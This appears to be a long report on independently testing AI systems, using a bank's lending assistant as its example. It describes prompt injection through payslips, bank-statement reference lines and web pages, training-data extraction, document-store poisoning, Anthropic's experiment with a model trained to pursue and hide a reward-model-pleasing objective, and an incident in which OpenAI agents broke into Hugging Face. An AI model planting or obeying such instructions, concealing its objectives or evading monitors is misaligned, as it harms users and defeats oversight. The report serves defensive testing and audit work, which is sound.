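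An auditor could seldom use a drop in performance as a test for poisoning, because it requires an otherwise identical clean model for comparison. The drop may also be too small to notice. In the agent study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3 per cent.

### Testing for memorised private data

An outsider may also want to know whether particular records were in the training data. For example, the bank may say that it removed customers' names and account numbers from its loan records before training. A provenance record may support this, but testers can also check the claim against the model itself.

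In an extraction test, testers try to make the model reproduce its training data word for word. Suppose a bank promised that its lending assistant was not trained on customer records. If the assistant completes a real customer's record with an account number that nobody could have guessed, the record was almost certainly in the training data and the promise was false. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200. Failing to extract a record is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because models memorise only some of their training data and another method might recover more.

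Membership inference is a narrower test of whether one particular record was in the training data. Testers usually check whether the model predicts that record better than similar records it was not trained on. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried an especially strong version on models of up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the area under the ROC curve stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This is too weak to settle a dispute over whether one customer's record was used.

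The comparison can also mislead. If all the suspected records date from 2019 and all the comparison records from 2025, the test may detect only that the model is more familiar with older text. Testers can avoid this by inventing a few hundred customers, choosing half of them at random and adding that half to the data before training. They can then compare how the model treats the two halves, which differ only in whether the model was trained on them. This gives a fair estimate of how much the model memorises, but testers have to be involved before training begins.

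## How is the data a system reads in use tested?

Clean training data does not protect the lending assistant from what it reads after launch. It takes in new material every day, and strangers write much of it. Testers therefore start by listing the assistant's operational data and asking who can write to each source. For the bank, the list might look like this:

| What the assistant reads | Example | Who can write to it |
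|---|---|---|
| User input | Chat messages and payslips | Any applicant |
| Web pages | The website of an applicant's employer | The site's owner, and anyone who can post comments there |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy and notes on earlier cases | Bank staff, and applicants whose letters end up in the notes |
| Tool results | Credit reports and bank statements | The credit agency, other lenders, and anyone who sends the applicant money |
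| Stored memory | A summary of last month's conversation | The assistant, based on whatever it read at the time |
| Feedback | Ratings and corrections of its answers | Applicants and loan officers |

Some of the people who write what the assistant reads are easy to overlook. The sender of a payment often writes the reference line on a bank statement, so a stranger could send a penny to put a sentence in front of the assistant in a document that looks trustworthy. A bad instruction saved in the assistant's memory can affect later conversations even after the bank has deleted the document it came from. Feedback may have no effect for months and then change the assistant's behaviour when the bank trains on it.

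The danger also depends on what the assistant can do. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports a review of 100 commercial and public agents, which found that 98 per cent combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take outbound actions. The lending assistant has all three if it can email applicants.

### Why a model follows instructions in a payslip

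Ordinary software has a similar weakness called SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, and the database may run that text as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text apart, so the database never runs the text.

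A language model has no such separation. The bank's instructions, the applicant's question and the payslip all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may therefore never fully fix prompt injection as they can SQL injection. They can label the payslip as data and train the model to give priority to the bank's instructions. This makes attacks harder, but the model only learns a tendency to follow that priority, and nothing enforces it.

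David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The article recommends limiting that authority with ordinary code. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more authority than that person. Under this rule, a payslip could not make the lending assistant do anything the applicant was not already allowed to do.

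Testers can check such limits without fooling the model. They assume that a planted instruction has worked, make the request the attacker would want, and see whether the surrounding software refuses it. If the loan system never lets the assistant waive a document check, the test should give the same result every time. A filter that blocks known phrases is much weaker because, as David C notes, attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

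People are already planting instructions for AI systems on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches for these instructions by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Some were harmless, such as a request that the AI tweet like a bird. Others told agents to delete files or reveal secret keys, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a page with full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Google saw a 32 per cent relative rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. That increase doesn't show how common these cases are or whether any agent followed the instructions. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

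### The ChatGPT Agent test

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version.

The team found two new vulnerabilities in the software. At first it thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, CAISI's name for indirect prompt injection, and got past those protections. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could reach during that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack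 immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

Software testers working alone might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities as unexploitable, as CAISI's team nearly did, and model testers alone might have hijacked the agent without discovering how much damage it could then do. The case is good evidence for Sinha and colleagues' view that one engagement should test both the software and the model. It also suggests why a repair can be quick even though prompt injection has no complete fix. An attack that needs several flaws fails when developers close one of them. OpenAI does not say which part it changed, or how many attempts the figure of one half is based on.

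Some attacks on AI agents work without fooling the model. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents was open to cross-site request forgery, an old kind of web attack in which a malicious page makes a logged-in person's browser send an unintended request. One employee who fell for a phishing message could have launched an agent under the attacker's control, and a benchmark of planted instructions would not have found the flaw.

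### How well agents resisted planted instructions in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each contestant controlled part of one source, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent also hid the action from its user. In one, an assistant checking for urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

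About 3 per cent of roughly 272,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped to analyse the results, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A bank that wants demanding test attacks should therefore collect them from contests against robust models.

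Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to discover or guess both, but may also be able to adapt over several exchanges, which the contest did not allow.

Newer models have done better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces July results from a benchmark that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5 per cent against its predecessor, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If 50 determined fraudsters a month attacked the lending assistant and the same rates held, about one would succeed against Opus 5 and ten against GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica reports that Anthropic's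 models came close behind the two leading Google models on Gray Swan's December tracker. Gray Swan now labels its benchmark version 2.0, so the July and December figures may not be comparable.

Safeguards around the model also affect how often attacks succeed. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's own test of Opus 5 in a web browser. Attacks succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time against the model without extra safeguards. After Anthropic added checks on what the model read and a separate program to review risky actions, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios.

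Another 2026 test, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), found much worse results. Each of the eight leading models tested failed in most of the 147 adversarial workplace scenarios. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, a vendor in this market that gains if customers are worried, but the scenarios and the definition of failure may explain the gap just as well. Because the two benchmarks' results differ so much, the bank cannot rely on either one's failure rate and has to test its own assistant with its own kinds of documents.

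A large number of successful attacks may mean little. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another produced 4,282. Researchers retrained copies of a small model on each collection and then tried new attacks on both. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty tasks are too few to rule out chance, though the pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Testers should at least group their successful attacks by technique before they report a total.

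The same researchers built a defence that stopped nearly all off-the-shelf attacks on a public benchmark. Attackers who repeatedly rewrote their instructions over about 250 tries still broke up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, which the team had chosen as known weak spots. NIST had earlier reported a similar problem with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted familiar attacks but did much worse against new ones designed for it.

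A test should also measure whether the agent still does its job, because an assistant that rejected every payslip would never be fooled by a doctored one but would be no use to the bank. In one comparison in the same experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' defence, but the agent it protected completed only 16 per cent of its users' tasks.

### Searching a document store for planted content

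Many systems look up documents before they answer. Typically, software splits each document into passages and converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with each question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. To poison the document collection, an attacker has to get a document into it, get the software to retrieve that document for the right questions, and get the retrieved text to influence the answer.

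Testers can measure these steps separately with their own harmless documents. Suppose they send the bank a letter saying that its offices close on St Osric's Day, an invented holiday, and the letter ends up in the case notes. They ask the assistant 200 ordinary questions about opening hours. If the software retrieves the letter for 30 questions and the assistant repeats the false claim in 12 of those answers, the retrieval rate is 15 per cent and the letter influences 40 per cent of the answers for which it is retrieved. The bank could lower the retrieval rate by keeping applicants' letters out of searches for bank policy. Labelling the letters as unverified might make the assistant less likely to repeat false claims from the letters it retrieves.

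Finding something that an attacker has already planted is harder. Testers can compare the text that software extracts from a file with what a person sees on the page. This can reveal hidden instructions like those in the pages Help Net Security described, which used near-transparent or one-pixel text. Testers can also look for passages that come up for many unrelated questions, and use hashes, as they would for training data, to compare each policy document with the copy held by the department that wrote it.

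These checks may all miss a new document that plainly says self-employed applicants need no tax return, because it contains no hidden text and no command to an AI. Someone who knows the lending policy has to read it. The bank can remove such a document at once, but it must also clear any stored memories and saved answers based on it.

### Checking for leaks between customers

A document store can also show one customer's records to another. To check for this, testers invent two customers, Ada and Ben, and give each a few facts that nobody could guess, such as a loan reference and an employer with an odd name. They log in as Ada and try to get Ben's facts by asking for them directly, by requesting "similar cases", and by uploading a document that contains an instruction to find them. Then they swap accounts and try again.

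The testers should inspect the passages that the software retrieved as well as the assistant's replies. If Ben's payslip reached the model during Ada's conversation, the separation between customers has already failed, even if the reply didn't mention Ben. A differently worded question might reveal his details. The safest design checks Ada's permissions in ordinary code before the search, so that Ben's documents never enter the prompt. Telling the model to keep customers' information private isn't enough, because a planted instruction may override it.

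Memory needs the same test over a longer period. Testers can tell the assistant a secret as Ben on Monday, then ask for it as Ada on Tuesday and again after the next software update.

### Tracing an action to its source

Suppose the logs show that the assistant waived a document check. It had read a payslip, two policy passages, a credit report and a note in its memory, and any of these could have been the cause. Asking the assistant won't establish which one it was, because, as Dziemian and colleagues warn, a compromised model may invent a plausible reason for what it did.

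Investigators need a log of everything that entered the prompt, with the origin and exact version of each item, and of every action the assistant then took. David C suggests that logs may need to include the model's full input and output, as well as its tool use. Failed actions are also worth recording, because an attacker often has to refine an attack and the early failures may give a warning. For a note in memory, the log should also identify the document or conversation that produced it, so that investigators can trace the note back further than the assistant.

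With such a log, investigators can replay the event in a copy of the system, removing one source at a time. Because the model's answers vary, they have to run each version many times. If the assistant waives the check in 20 of 50 replays with the payslip and in none of 50 without it, the payslip almost certainly contributed. They can then restore the payslip without the suspicious line to test whether that line was responsible. Sometimes two sources cause the action only together, for example when a payslip refers to an exception described in a planted policy note. Removing either would then stop the action, and investigators should report both.

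People can't do this for every conversation. Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' logs are too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. Good logs also don't stop an attack. Help Net Security reports that, in the review of 100 agents, 37 per cent scored well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm, and that a further 38 per cent could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to react.

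### Tampering and drift

An assistant's behaviour can also change without an attacker. Drift is a change over time in the live data that a system receives, or in what that data implies. A new tax year may bring a new payslip layout that the assistant misreads. In a recession, the same income and savings may imply a higher risk of default than before. Like tampering, both kinds of drift can increase the number of wrong decisions.

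Lenders often monitor drift with the population stability index. They sort applications into groups and compare each group's current share, *a*, with its earlier share, *e*. The index is the sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all groups. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action. If self-employed people rise from 20 to 30 per cent of applicants, and salaried people fall from 80 to 70 per cent, the index is about 0.05.

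Suppose that 10 of 5,000 applications a month normally name a certain small employer, and a fraud ring with forged payslips raises this to 70. If applications are divided into those that name the employer and those that don't, the index is only about 0.02. The attack changes the index less than an innocent change in the mix of customers does, and both fall below the usual limit. Analysts would do better to look for a sudden jump in one small group, although an honest employer that has just hired 60 people could cause the same jump.

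A patient attacker can make tampering look like drift. If someone adds two false case notes a week, a monitor that compares each month with the previous one may never raise an alarm, because each month's false notes become part of the baseline for the next. Comparing the data with a fixed earlier period as well makes a slow change easier to see. Tampering can also look normal on the open web. ExecutiveGov describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. Software that only counts topics could fail to distinguish a large number of such articles from ordinary news coverage.

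Analysts can narrow down why an assistant's decisions have changed by keeping a fixed set of old applications and a saved copy of the document store. They run the old applications through the current assistant several times with the saved store and several times with today's. If the decisions differ from the original ones even with the saved store, the model or the software around it has probably changed. If they differ only with today's store, analysts can remove recent documents in batches until the old decisions return. If they differ with neither, the change is probably in the new applications.

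These comparisons show where the change is but not whether anyone intended it. Either a fraudster or a careless policy editor might write that self-employed applicants need no tax return. To tell them apart, the bank has to find out whose login added the sentence, whether that person remembers doing it, and who has received loans because of it.

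## Who counts as independent, and what access do they need?

The company that would suffer most from a bad test result usually decides which outsiders may examine a language model and how much they see. Similarly, investigators can learn whose login changed a bank's lending policy only if the bank lets them see its records.

### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
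|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | The developer | The developer's managers | The developer | The developer's leaders, if the team persuades them |
| Hired or invited outside team | The developer, or the team's own donors | Both sides, by negotiation | The team, usually after the developer has reviewed the draft | The developer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Both sides, under a voluntary agreement | Either side, within the agreement | The developer |
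| Uninvited researcher | A university, an employer or nobody | The researcher | The researcher | The developer |

A developer's own red team knows the system well and can start work long before release. Its standing in the company determines whether anyone acts on its findings, as with effective challenge in banks. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, reports testimony from Zico Kolter, whose company Gray Swan counts OpenAI as a customer. Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. The campaign found this encouraging but lacked details of when and why the committee had acted.

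Outside teams often accept money or computing power from the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these teams' assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Stan Ventures, summarising OpenAI's policy, reports that payment never depends on a favourable result and that OpenAI reviews drafts only to keep out confidential or risky information. These terms rule out the most direct forms of influence, but a team that embarrasses the developer may still worry about whether it will be invited back.

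In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR began by telling readers that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers can take these restrictions into account, but they can't tell what METR would have written without them.

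Invited testers may also have very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

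A government institute needs the developer's cooperation, though not its money. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute that later became CAISI test new models before and after release, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported. The institute offers safety feedback, which the companies can ignore because the agreements are voluntary. OpenAI itself published the account of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent.

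Uninvited researchers choose their own questions and can publish, within the law, without anyone's approval, but they usually have the least access. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because their own hospitals held both its scores and the patients' records. Someone studying a commercial language model from outside rarely has anything comparable, and has to work with what every customer can see.

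### What each level of access reveals

A tester using the public interface can do what a customer or a criminal can do, such as try jailbreaks, plant instructions in documents and look for memorised training text. The developer has to reveal almost nothing confidential. But if the model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus, the tester can't tell whether it could have given a correct explanation.

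For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The railfree version could do more harm than the public one if a stranger got hold of the login, so the developer has to trust everyone who uses it. The raw chain of thought is commercially sensitive, because a rival could train its own model on it. METR connected remotely, so the weights stayed at OpenAI.

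With the weights, testers can examine the model's internal activity, calculate attacks, scan for backdoors, or retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A leak of the weights would do far more harm, because anyone who copied them would have the model, and the developer could not recall it or block its misuse. The developer can reduce this risk by having testers run their experiments on the developer's own computers.

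Training data can show where a model's behaviour came from and whether someone tampered with the data, but the public sees very little of it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero on disclosure of how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models, because the company named only broad categories such as publicly available information and material from users. Giving a tester access to the data may expose trade secrets, personal information and evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

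Other questions are about the company as much as the model. The bank's assistant may have excellent monitoring software whose alarms nobody reads. To find that out, a tester needs logs, incident reports and conversations with staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026) propose that outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. They point out that most outside tests have used a remote connection to a model before release, so evaluators learn little about how the developer itself uses AI. Such tests would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

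Internal records may also become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warned that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching. Evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work.

Charnock and colleagues accept that this access has drawbacks. Evaluators on site will come across secrets unrelated to their assessment, may uncover wrongdoing that exposes the company to lawsuits, and take up employees' time. Suggested precautions include supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Working on site can be more secure than working remotely, because sensitive systems stay on the company's premises. But supervision can weaken an assessment, since an engineer may be less frank about a problem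 when a manager is present.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of what auditors can do with different kinds of access. One group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and four other teams then tried to discover it.

The objective involved reward models. A reward model is a second AI, trained to imitate human judgement, that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well, even when the score is a mistake. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette.

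The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on AI-written documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five as a test. The model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. The only link between these behaviours was that the model had been taught that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. The model at first readily admitted this, so they also trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

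The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours. They asked each team to explain what caused that behaviour and to list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. To be correct, a team had to attribute the behaviours to mistakes in reward models and identify all 52.

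Some investigators talked to the model and noted its quirks, such as putting chocolate in sushi. Others had it rate its own personality, and its self-rating for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10. When they had it continue a supposedly private note, the text it produced sometimes described avoiding any mention of reward models.

The teams' breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. They could then read the full list or ask the model to tell them everything it could about the subject. All three teams with access to the data answered correctly, and the team without it failed.

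In the most successful team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features" that people can often interpret. The researchers gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one connected with texts about reward models' mistakes. They later found that simply searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well.

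The autoencoder did better on a harder problem. A search based on a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But features connected with reward models' mistakes were active while the model was writing such a recipe, and the researchers showed that these features caused the model to add chocolate by switching them on and off. An auditor would need both the model's internals and its training data to trace the behaviour all the way back like this.

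The experiment is too small to show that training data is the most valuable thing an auditor can have. If data made no difference and one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the team without data was the one that failed. The teams also had different members, methods and access to the model, so nobody can separate the effect of the data from that of the weights or of skill. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign many teams to each combination of access and repeat the exercise with several models.

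The design also favoured the teams with data, because the researchers had taught the model its objective through documents that stated it explicitly. Anthropic warns that a real fault may not come from such documents, and advises against drawing strong conclusions about how the teams compared. The teams also had a large hint, since they knew that something was wrong with the model.

The *ToxScreen* backdoor scans, which used the weights without the training data, also suggest that weights alone are often not enough. But the scans had no comparison group with access to the data, and they looked for trigger phrases rather than hidden objectives.

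### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise, and they also found new flaws.

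OpenAI's conditions were strict, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both researchers had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal any removals. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

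The two nonprofits also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and that later invitations brought the total to six. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Three people could not read all the material, far too much for a team that size, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

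In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In negotiations over the details, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

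Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they covered. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

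Anthropic compared METR's role with that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the places they have time to reach, but nobody knows what problems exist elsewhere. A bank inspector also works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

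OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The largest project with published terms is Apollo Research's. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

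Apollo Research's terms are clearly better than those of the summer exercise. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers at least know that information is missing.

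Critics said the programme was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones made similar criticisms and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

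In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi raises the more basic objection that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission if the purpose is assurance, because customers and regulators mostly have only the company's word on this. The projects could still be useful. Two people with an escort found real flaws in three weeks, so six people with four months may well find more. But these terms still let them see less than an employee can, and Altman's promise was about employees' access.

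### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is of limited use if they are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too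 much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI disputes these accounts. It said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

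Neither account includes enough evidence for an outsider to judge which is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and someone with sincere concerns about safety can still break the rules. But the dispute can affect future assessments whichever side is right. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. If an engineer is nervous about talking, an evaluator may never learn what they left out of an interview. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, settled before the work begins, would protect both the engineer and the company's secrets. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

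### Who should pay?

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. Under that policy, OpenAI did not pay for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But METR gets free use of AI products and access to unreleased models, and it acknowledges that these "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Personal ties are common too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She left partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations, and described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Her experience could make her a better-informed critic of the company or a more sympathetic one.

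Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has a more obvious conflict of interest. In September the company chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and it pays Faculty directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

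Financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine, and this has led to scandals. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and approved its accounts until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. The following year the United States barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients several other services, such as bookkeeping, and created a board to inspect audit firms. A listed company must have an audit, and if it withholds important records, the auditor can refuse to give an opinion, which investors will notice. An AI company that refuses an evaluator's request faces no comparable penalty unless the evaluator is free to publicise the refusal.

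Security firms also depend on their clients' money. A client that fears a break-in has good reason to want its testers to find flaws, because any they miss could seriously harm the client. That reason is weaker when the harm would fall on other people, such as loan applicants. The supervisor's role in a CBEST test is therefore more important, because the bank pays for the test.

Refusing payment makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer, but someone else then has to pay its staff. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. That would take many more people than METR's six at Anthropic, and donors would have to pay them for years. A fee on all large developers could raise the money instead, and if a separate body hired the evaluators, no developer could choose its own. The law would probably have to require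 the fee, since developers with something to hide would have the least reason to pay it voluntarily.

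## How much does a red-team result prove?

One repeatable attack proves that a flaw exists, but a test that finds no flaws is harder to interpret. If the team testing the bank's lending assistant gets no loans approved with doctored payslips, the assistant may be robust, or the testers may have stopped after an afternoon. A reader can't tell which without knowing how hard the testers tried.

### What 300 failed attempts mean

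Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects another. If that chance were 1 per cent, the probability of the team failing 300 times in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 300 failures in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 1 per cent. The rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts.

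A limit of 1 per cent per attempt is only partly reassuring, because attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. So after 300 failed test attempts, a fraud ring could still have a better-than-even chance of beating the assistant within 100 tries.

Ruling out rarer failures takes far more attempts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers need 299 clean results to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent at this standard, and 2,995 to rule out one in 1,000. The largest of the eight test sets in the study has 2,100 prompts. The bank would need about 300,000 clean conversations to support its claim that fewer than one in 100,000 leaks another customer's data.

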